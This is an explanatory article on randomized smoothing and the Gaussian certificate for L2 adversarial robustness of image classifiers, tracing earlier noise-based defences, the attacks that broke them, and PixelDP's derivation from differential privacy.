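# The Gaussian smoothing certificate for L2 robustness and why it is tight

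## The smoothed classifier and what a certificate says about it

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose answers come with a proof of stability. A classifier is any function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Smoothing a classifier means adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times, running the classifier on each noisy copy, and returning the class that comes up most often. The Gaussian smoothing certificate is a short formula that turns the frequencies of the two most common classes into a distance. No change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

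The method is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen class, and for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found one that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classified a series of these altered photographs as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks often give such wrong answers with high confidence.

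To speak of small changes one needs a measure of size. Write x for the input, a list of d numbers (for an image, the colour values of its pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1), and δ for the perturbation, the change an adversary adds to it. The L2 norm of δ is its ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who proved the formula in its present form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate how large a perturbation of length 1.0 is. On the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, it could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, it would change each by less than 1.

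A radius this small is still worth certifying, because adversarial examples can lie about this close. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, in convolutional networks with random weights, a single step along the gradient will usually change the answer, and that the length of the step need not grow with the size of the image. For typical inputs the length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. Their result is for untrained networks, and the proof does not determine the constant, so it does not give 1.0 or any other specific distance.

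### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. Researchers train a network in a new way, run the known attacks against it and report that they fail. The best known of these defences is adversarial training, which finds adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. As Cohen and colleagues put it, one can usually say only that a specific attack found no adversarial example, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which adversarial training countered single-step attacks, attackers moved to multi-step ones, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke distillation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still describes many mitigations in machine learning as empirical, adopted because they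 appear to work in practice.

A certified defence comes with a theorem that gives, for each input, a region, often a ball of some radius, within which the classifier's answer provably does not change. Some certification methods are exact and decide whether a class-changing perturbation exists within the radius. Others, including smoothing, are conservative, meaning that they certify only safe inputs but may miss some of them. Smoothing also has a small, controllable chance of wrongly certifying an input, because the class frequencies have to be estimated from a sample. In 2019 the exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and the other conservative methods had not proved feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing was feasible on networks of that size because it treats the network as a black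 box.

### The definitions and the formula

Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues suggest why noise might help. One of their small networks for handwritten digits misclassified every image after adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, the same network misclassified only 4.3% of images. This suggests that adversarial examples lie close to the image but a random step seldom lands on one, so they should have little effect on a vote over many random steps.

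Call the original classifier f, the base classifier. Let ε be Gaussian noise with noise level σ, meaning that every coordinate of the input receives its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The certificate depends on two probabilities. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns the most likely class on the noisy input, and the runner-up probability p_B is that of the second most likely class. Nobody can compute these exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate them by running f on many noisy copies of the input. The formula stays valid with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

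The last ingredient is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and the inverse Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, from a probability to the matching z. Since 90% of draws fall below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. By symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

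and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which rests on an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, is that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R. It assumes nothing about f. The base classifier may be a network of any architecture and size, or not a network at all, and it may even be random.

Take σ = 0.5, and suppose that f returns "panda" on 90% of noisy copies of a photograph and "gibbon" on the other 10%. Then

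R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64.

The smoothed classifier g returns "panda" for every perturbation with L2 norm below 0.64. For example, an attacker can change one pixel value by up to 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each, without changing the output.

When the two probabilities add up to 1, as here, the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Some values:

| Noise level σ | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
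|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

The radius is proportional to σ down each column and grows with the gap between the two probabilities along each row. As p_A approaches 1, R goes to infinity. This limit makes sense because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

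When there are more than two classes, the radius depends on the runner-up's probability as well as the top class's. Suppose again that p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, but that the remaining 10% is spread over many classes, none above 1%. The radius rises from 0.64 to 0.90. The top class also doesn't need a majority. With the same σ, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2 still give a radius of 0.15.

### Why the noise cannot simply go up

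Increasing σ does not always increase the certified radius. R is proportional to σ when p_A and p_B are fixed, but both probabilities depend on σ, since more noise can make the picture harder for f to classify. In the panda example, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the radius only if p_A stays at 0.9. If p_A falls below about 0.74, the radius is smaller than it was at σ = 0.5, and if p_A falls below p_B, the smoothed classifier predicts another class.

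A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to do well on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ added. This helps, but the noise still lowers accuracy in their ImageNet results, which they computed on a sample of 500 test images. The table gives certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the ordinary accuracy of g.

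| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points but gives certificates at radii that the lower noise levels do not reach. (The zeros appear because, with 100,000 noisy copies, the estimate of p_A cannot get close enough to 1 to certify a radius above about 3.8σ.) No noise level is best at every radius. At radius 1.0, the middle level has higher certified accuracy than the highest, 37% to 33%, even though its σ is half as large. σ therefore has to be chosen with a radius in mind, and the same σ then applies to every input.

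The amount of noise an image can tolerate also depends on its resolution. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one halves the standard deviation of the noise and largely preserves the content, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can tolerate roughly twice the σ. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a hummingbird that is easy to make out under noise of σ = 0.5 at 224 × 224 pixels but hard to make out at 56 × 56. The formula for the radius does not contain the dimension d, and a fixed radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image. Higher resolution partly compensates for this by allowing a larger σ, and therefore a larger radius.

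### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, not f. In the panda example, there may well be a perturbation of length 0.1 that makes f output "gibbon" when run once on the altered image without noise, and the theorem does not rule this out. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which requires running f many times on each input.

The certificate also guarantees only that g's prediction stays constant within the radius, not that it is correct. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues returned the right class on 69% of their ImageNet test images and abstained on 1%. On the other 30%, it returned g's actual prediction, which was wrong. The formula assigns a positive radius to those inputs too, since it only requires that p_A exceed p_B. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores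 its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75, which is useless but receives a certificate for every input.

They also conclude that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or has already been altered by an attacker, because both kinds of input can have one. This is right, but the certificate is still useful to the deployer. If the radius around the image received is larger than any change the attacker could have made, then g would have given the same answer on the original image. That answer may still be wrong, which is why certified accuracy counts only the inputs that g classifies correctly.

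### The question behind the formula

The formula depends on f only through how often f returns each of the two leading classes on noise centred at x. When an attacker moves the input to x + δ, g takes its vote over noise centred at x + δ, where f has not been run. The certificate therefore has to bound how much f's class frequencies can change when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ, given only the frequencies at x.

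The two clouds of noise overlap, which limits how much the vote can change from one to the other. The set of all points at which f returns "panda" has probability 0.9 under the first cloud and some other probability under the second. The set itself is the same in both cases, and if the clouds lie close together, the probability of any set can change only a little. Any bound on this change yields a certificate, because the answer of g stands as long as the runner-up cannot overtake the top class. In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability of "panda" from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and it takes a move of at least 0.64 to lower it to 0.5.

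The overlap depends only on the length of δ relative to σ, because the noise is the same in every direction, so the certified region is a ball in L2 distance. The noise is much longer than δ overall but not much larger along δ's direction, which qualifies Cohen and colleagues' description of large random perturbations that "drown out" small adversarial ones. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64, but nearly all of that length lies in directions perpendicular to δ. Along δ, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a perturbation of length 0.64 shifts the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations.

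The certificates differ in how tightly they limit the change between the two clouds. Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu et al. in 2018 used votes over noisy inputs as a defence but proved no guarantee. Lecuyer et al. proved the first guarantee in February 2018, for a method they called PixelDP, using inequalities from differential privacy. In September 2018 Li et al. obtained a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The formula above followed in February 2019, with a proof that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f. By mid-2019 Levine et al. and Salman et al. had derived the same radius from a limit on how fast the smoothed probabilities can change.

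## Noise as a defence before there were guarantees, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 and early 2018 several groups defended neural networks with random noise and tested the defences only by attacking them. They added noise to the training data, the input image or the inside of the network. Some classified an image with a single random draw, while others took a vote or an average over many. This difference matters for certification because a classifier that relies on a single draw has no fixed answer to certify.

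### Noise during training only

The simplest of these defences used noise only in training. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on images with Gaussian noise added, then classified new images without it. They objected that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions, usually one per training image, and leaves it easy to fool in the others. Gaussian noise covers many directions at once. They also expected the noise to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from each training image. They capped the output of each unit so that a small change to the input could not keep growing from layer to layer.

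A network trained on noisy images gives a fixed answer for each input, but it does no averaging at test time. A low average error on noisy images does not rule out adversarial examples nearby, as the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues showed. Training on noise does not guarantee high accuracy on noisy test images either. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise, while an ordinary network reached 95% on clean test images.

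### Votes and averages over many draws

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) first altered an image of a handwritten 0 so that a network read it as each of the other nine digits in turn. They used the attacks of Carlini and Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class and were among the strongest of the time. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each altered image. For most of the altered images, the network classified the majority of these points as 0. In these cases, the attack had moved the image just across a class boundary, and most of its neighbourhood still lay on the correct side.

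The region-based classifier returns the class that fills the largest share of the cube around the input. It estimates the shares by classifying 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the cube. The cube was made as large as possible without losing accuracy on a validation set. On a scale from 0 to 1, this let each pixel value move by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits but only 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% for the digits and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

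In the first tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong class, always succeeded against the base network but succeeded against the vote on only 0.2% of attempts for digits and 2.6% for CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong had computed these attacks on the base network, since the vote has no gradient to follow, and then tried the altered images on the vote. An attack that stops just past the base network's boundary produces the kind of image that the vote corrects. When they set the attack to go further past the boundary, it succeeded every time on both datasets. For attacks that accept any wrong class, the average L2 norm needed rose from 1.35 to 1.58 for digits and from 0.11 to 0.19 for CIFAR-10. The vote made these attacks harder, but by much less than the first figures suggest.

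In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) put noise inside the network as well as on the input. They added Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, in training and at test time. They averaged the class probabilities over 50 passes, although about 10 gave nearly the same accuracy. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the input and 0.1 in the later layers. Training with the noise was essential, because adding it only at test time to an ordinary network reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack.

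The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a Carlini–Wagner attack that they adapted to the noise. The parameter c is the weight the attack puts on changing the class relative to keeping the perturbation small, so a larger c means a stronger attack.

| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.06 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90% | 86% | 79% | 67% | 35% |
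| Noise in training only, with capped units | 75% | 48% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| Adversarial training, single-step | 27% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| None | 30% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The second row is the method of Zantedeschi and colleagues. It helped here, but on another dataset, STL-10, Liu and colleagues found it less accurate under attack than an undefended model. The third row uses a weak form of adversarial training. The stronger multi-step form did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

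Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for adding noise at test time: it disturbs the gradients that attackers rely on, and averaging over it makes the prediction more accurate. They also tried to explain the effect of noise in training. For small σ, the average loss (the measure of error that training minimises) under noise is approximately

loss without noise + (σ²/2) × Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Assuming that the loss is convex, they read the extra term as a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change. This reading is too generous, because second derivatives measure how fast a slope changes and not how steep it is. Even a correct version would describe only what training favours and would not give a safe distance for any particular image.

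### Random resizing and random pruning

Other defences used randomness other than Gaussian noise. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. In their main tests, each prediction used one pattern. They tested on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. Adding the random step to Inception-v3, a standard network, lowered accuracy on these images only to 97.3%. A Carlini–Wagner attack computed without knowledge of the random step reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0%, but the randomised network still classified 96.9% of the altered images correctly.

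They also tested the method against attackers who knew about the random step and looked for one perturbation that worked on 21 chosen patterns at once. Accuracy fell to 62.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and to 32.8% under a large single-step attack. They ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as computationally impossible. For a defence competition in 2017, they combined the method with an adversarially trained network and averaged predictions over 30 patterns per image. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists the entry in second place, while adversarial training alone came 56th of 107.

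Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomised the network's units. At each layer their method draws units at random, with replacement, and sets every unit it never draws to zero. The chance of drawing a unit is proportional to the size of its output. If a unit has share p of the layer's total output and the method makes r draws, the unit survives with probability

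1 − (1 − p)^r.

The method divides each surviving unit's output by its probability of surviving, which keeps the unit's average output unchanged. In a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 draws, a unit with an output of average size survives 63% of the time. A unit with an output one tenth as large survives 9.5% of the time, and when it does, its output is multiplied by 10.5.

On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under a multi-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 on a 256-step scale, the original network's accuracy fell to 31.0%, while the pruned network, with its output averaged over several passes, kept 76.7%. Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights or to the units' outputs, but neither helped. They left open why pruning worked when the other methods did not.

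### Why a single draw cannot be certified

A classifier that makes one random draw per prediction can return different classes for the same image. In the panda example, a single draw on the unaltered photograph returns "gibbon" one time in ten, so someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting "gibbon" at least once. Because the answer already varies at distance zero, there is no radius within which it stays the same. At best, one could prove that the probability of "panda" stays above some level.

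The vote removes this difficulty because it depends on the probabilities themselves, which are fixed for a given x, so the most probable class is fixed too. Random draws are needed only to estimate the probabilities. If one of two classes has probability 0.6, a vote over 1,000 draws returns the other class less than once in a billion times. Averaging class probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, also gives fixed scores in the limit of many draws.

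An answer that stays the same from run to run can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over 50 passes was about 8 points more accurate than a single pass under weaker attacks, but less accurate once the average perturbation was longer than about 0.93. They suggested that under a strong attack most draws are wrong, so the average is wrong too, while a single draw is still occasionally right. These occasional correct draws raise the measured accuracy of a single-draw defence without making any of its answers reliable.

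### Attacks that average over the noise

In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest. The paper's title refers to defences that make this gradient missing or useless. Seven of the nine relied on this effect, and new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

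Random defences obfuscate gradients because each gradient an attacker computes depends on one random draw and may point the wrong way for the next. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by averaging. If t is a random transformation of the input, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where f now stands for the network's numerical output for a class, E for the average over the random draws and ∇ for the gradient. In words, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average. An attacker can therefore compute gradients for several random draws, average them and take a step in the resulting direction. With ten draws, the random error is about a third as large as with one.

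| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in its authors' own attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 50.8–76.7% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Random image transformations (Guo et al.) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The pruning figures are for changes of about 4 steps out of 256 per colour value; at 8 steps, the new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Guo and colleagues' strongest defences deleted random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. These operations have no usable gradient, so the attack also replaced them with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients.

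For random resizing, the attack sampled from the 12,528 possible patterns, whereas the earlier attack by Xie and colleagues had used the same 21 throughout and produced perturbations that worked mainly on those 21. Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which an attack on an image counted only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Resizing still scored 0.0%, and pruning scored below 10% at the larger perturbation size. Taking a vote over repeated runs would not have corrected the result for images misclassified this consistently.

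Averaging gradients cannot fully explain how Athalye and colleagues broke the pruning defence. They write that Dhillon and colleagues tried only single-step attacks, but the pruning paper does report a multi-step attack, which already averaged ten gradients per step. That attack took only four steps at the perturbation size in the table, however, while Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for at least 100. They also corrected a numerical fault in which dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. This fault may partly explain why pruning seemed to work where plain Gaussian noise had failed.

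In the pruning paper's own results, the defended network kept 76.7% accuracy against attacks computed on itself, but only 50.8% against attacks computed on the original, undefended network. An attacker with full access to the defence can use either attack, so the one computed on the defended network was clearly not finding the best perturbations. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among five signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had come to treat these signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of obfuscation do not show them. Measuring accuracy in plain Gaussian noise is a check that needs no gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* applied this check to several defences already known to mask gradients and found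 that none of them improved accuracy in noise.

The nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested did not include region-based classification, Random Self-Ensemble or the noise-trained networks of Zantedeschi and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner addressed the noise-trained networks in a 2017 paper, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The 2018 results neither confirm nor refute the published figures for the other two.

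### What averaging achieves, and for which kinds of noise

Noise that only makes gradients harder to estimate makes an attack harder without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Averaging over noise can instead change the function under attack. Suppose f switches from one class to another at a flat boundary. The probability of the second class under Gaussian noise is then Φ(t/σ), where t is the distance past the boundary. With σ = 0.5, it takes a move of 1.28 to raise this probability from 10% to 90%, whereas f itself jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. An attacker who knows the averaged function and its gradient exactly still has to move that far.

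Whether averaging protects an arbitrary f depends on the noise. Random resizing can turn an image x into at most 12,528 others, and a perturbation δ generally moves every one of them to a point where f was not evaluated for x. How often f returns each class at x therefore does not limit how often it does so at x + δ, even when the average covers every possible resizing. Pruning has the same weakness because it also has finitely many outcomes, and a change to the input can alter all of them.

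Cao and Gong's cube covers a whole region, but in many dimensions two neighbouring cubes hardly overlap. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0002 each is a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 0.011, yet the old and new cubes share only about two ten-millionths of their volume. Two Gaussian clouds with the same standard deviation per coordinate, moved by the same amount, overlap by 63%. A vote over the cube has a fixed answer, but the vote frequencies alone therefore cannot certify that answer against even this small change.

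Random Self-Ensemble comes closest to the later certificate. Its first layer adds Gaussian noise to the input. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier to be random, so we can treat everything after that layer, including the inner noise, as the base classifier. If Liu and colleagues had counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, an image whose top class won 90% of the draws at σ = 0.2 would have had a certified radius of 0.26. But nobody had yet proved such a bound when their paper first appeared. In a later version they noted that PixelDP used a very similar idea, but considered regularisation and ensembles a more relevant way to think about robustness than differential privacy.

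## PixelDP: the first guarantee, from differential privacy, February 2018

The missing bound came from research on privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) observed that differential privacy, a theory developed to protect databases, bounds how far a small change in the input can shift the distribution of a random output. They used it to prove a certified radius for predictions averaged over noise. Their method, PixelDP, produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet.

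### What differential privacy requires

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last by subtraction. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the count. One patient changes the true count by at most 1, and a shift of 1 is hard to detect if the noise is much larger.

Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

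P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) ∈ S) + γ.

The inequality lets a probability grow by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a fixed allowance γ. (Since ε conventionally denotes the privacy parameter, the noise, earlier written ε, is z from here on.) With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, an output that has probability 50% on one database has probability at most 55.3% on the other. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.72. The inequality also holds with d and d′ exchanged, so it limits falls in probability as well as rises.

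The definition also works for other kinds of small change. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and replace "differ in one record" with "differ by a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ L". The inequality then limits how far an attacker's perturbation can shift the distribution of the network's outputs, which is the kind of limit a certificate needs.

PixelDP uses the definition of differential privacy for robustness rather than privacy. It doesn't protect the privacy of the training data, as Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, and it doesn't keep the pixels secret. A hospital that published its noisy count a thousand times would reveal the true count, because the noise averages out. But PixelDP can run the network on any number of noisy copies, because it only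 needs the distribution of the outputs to be stable.

### From privacy to a stable prediction

Let A_k(x) be the score that the randomised network gives class k on input x. The scores lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and vary with each draw of the noise. PixelDP predicts the class with the highest expected score E(A_k(x)). The proof that this prediction is stable has two parts.

The first part shows that expected scores cannot change much. For any random quantity between 0 and 1, the expectation equals the area under the curve of its tail probabilities:

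E(A_k(x)) = ∫₀¹ P(A_k(x) > t) dt.

For each t, "the score of class k exceeds t" describes a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it:

P(A_k(x) > t) ≤ e^ε P(A_k(x + δ) > t) + γ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

E(A_k(x)) ≤ e^ε E(A_k(x + δ)) + γ.

Lecuyer and colleagues call this the expected output stability bound. They first stated it for outputs of either sign, but it can fail when outputs are negative. An algorithm that always returns −1 is perfectly private, but with γ = 0 the bound would require −1 ≤ −e^ε, which is false for every positive ε. They later corrected the statement. The error did not affect classification, because scores are never negative.

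The second part compares the top class k with any other class i. Rearranging the bound for class k gives the lowest expected score it can have after the attack. Exchanging x and x + δ in the bound for class i gives the highest score that class can have:

E(A_k(x + δ)) ≥ (E(A_k(x)) − γ) / e^ε

E(A_i(x + δ)) ≤ e^ε E(A_i(x)) + γ

The prediction stands if the first right-hand side is larger than the second for every other class. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting the terms in γ gives the robustness condition:

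E(A_k(x)) > e^(2ε) max E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^ε)γ,

where the maximum runs over all classes other than k. The factor e^ε appears squared because the top class may fall by one such factor while the runner-up rises by another.

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and γ = 0.05 in their experiments. The condition is then

E(A_k(x)) > 7.39 × max E(A_i(x)) + 0.186.

With only two classes, the top class needs an expected score of at least 0.903 to pass. The panda example narrowly fails because 0.9 is less than 0.739 + 0.186 = 0.925. If no other class has an expected score above 0.01, the top class needs only 0.26.

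In the robustness condition, γ adds a fixed amount to the lead that the top class's expected score must have. It is not the probability that the guarantee breaks, though writers on privacy often describe it that way and Phan and colleagues call it a "broken probability". Once the expected scores satisfy the condition, the conclusion holds with certainty for every δ up to the given size. The only chance of error comes from estimating the expected scores.

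### The noise layer

Lecuyer and colleagues make a network satisfy the privacy inequality by adding a noise layer. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ of the layers before it, which is the largest factor by which they can magnify a change in the input. If the noise is added directly to the image, no layers come before it and Δ = 1. If it is added after the first convolutional layer, a perturbation of length L can move that layer's output by up to ΔL, so the noise has to hide a shift of that size.

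The layers after the noise need no analysis, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. For any set S of final outputs, the network's output lands in S exactly when the noise layer's output is in the set of values that the later layers map into S. The privacy inequality holds for every set of noise-layer outputs, including this one. The later layers can therefore be arbitrarily large and irregular, as long as they take only the noisy values as input. A connection that carried the clean image around the noise layer would invalidate the guarantee.

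Noise can in principle be added deeper in the network, since sensitivities multiply from layer to layer, but some common operations have no useful sensitivity bound. One is standardisation, which rescales each image to a fixed variance. An attacker who lowers the variance makes the rescaling magnify the perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommended adding the noise early and relying on differential privacy's post-processing property to carry the guarantee through the later layers. When they put the noise after the first layer, they adjusted that layer's weights after each training step to keep its sensitivity close to 1.

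On CIFAR-10 with L = 0.1, the network with noise added after the first layer reached 88.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 85% for the network with noise added to the image, but adding noise to the image certified more images at radii above 0.05. With L = 0.3, the clean accuracies were 75.9% and 69.3%, and adding noise to the image gave 10 points more certified accuracy at radius 0.3.

For ImageNet, PixelDP puts the noise in a separate network, an auto-encoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. The auto-encoder adds noise after its first layer and outputs a cleaned-up image, which goes to the Inception-v3 classifier. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee for the auto-encoder's output also holds for Inception's output. The auto-encoder is much smaller than the classifier, so it takes less compute to train, and Inception's structure needed no change.

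### Averaging scores or counting votes

PixelDP estimates the expected scores by averaging over many draws of the noise. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the top score and upper confidence bounds on the others, and uses these bounds to test the robustness condition. Lecuyer and colleagues often needed 300 draws, which took 0.42 seconds per image, 42 times as long as a single pass.

The published version of PixelDP averages the class probabilities that the network outputs on each draw. Cohen and colleagues count votes instead: each draw contributes 1 to the class it favours and 0 to the rest. The PixelDP proof covers both, since a vote is also a score between 0 and 1. (An early version of the paper did count votes.)

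The choice between averaging scores and counting votes can greatly change the certified radius. Suppose that on every draw a network gives "panda" 0.7 and "gibbon" 0.3. The average scores are then 0.7 and 0.3, but every vote goes to "panda". By the formula derived below, the averages give a radius of about 0.14σ and the votes about 0.57σ. When Lecuyer and colleagues compared the two, votes gave higher certified accuracy, partly because voting widens the gap between the scores and partly because counts allow tighter confidence intervals. However, the voting classifier was slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

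### How much Gaussian noise is enough

It remains to connect ε and γ to the noise level. The standard result, known as the Gaussian mechanism, is that noise with

σ = (‖δ‖/ε) √(2 log(1.25/γ))

satisfies the (ε, γ) inequality for a shift of length ‖δ‖, provided that ε is at most 1. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, σ has to be 2.54 times the length of the perturbation.

One can see why Gaussian noise needs a γ by comparing the two clouds of noise, one centred at x and the other at x + δ. At the point x + z, the density of the first divided by the density of the second has the logarithm

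‖δ‖²/(2σ²) − (z·δ)/σ².

This quantity is normally distributed, with mean ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) and standard deviation ‖δ‖/σ. It is usually below ε, which gives the factor e^ε in the privacy inequality. But it has no upper limit, so it exceeds ε with some small probability, which γ has to cover. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, keeps the ratio bounded and allows γ = 0. Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace noise for certificates in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates.

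### The radius

Cohen and colleagues later derived PixelDP's radius in terms of the two class probabilities. Put the noise on the image and count votes, so that the expected scores are p_A and p_B. The robustness condition becomes

p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε)γ.

Solving the Gaussian mechanism for γ gives

γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²ε²/(2‖δ‖²)),

so a longer perturbation needs a larger allowance. Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives

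exp(−σ²ε²/(2‖δ‖²)) < (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B) / (1.25(1 + e^ε)).

The left side is positive, so this can hold only if p_A > e^(2ε) p_B, that is, if ε is below ½ log(p_A/p_B). Taking logarithms and solving for ‖δ‖ then gives the certified radius for one value of ε:

R(ε) = σε / √(2 log(1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B))).

Noise with a fixed σ satisfies the privacy inequality for a range of pairs (ε, γ). Each pair gives a valid radius, so we can choose ε to get the largest one.

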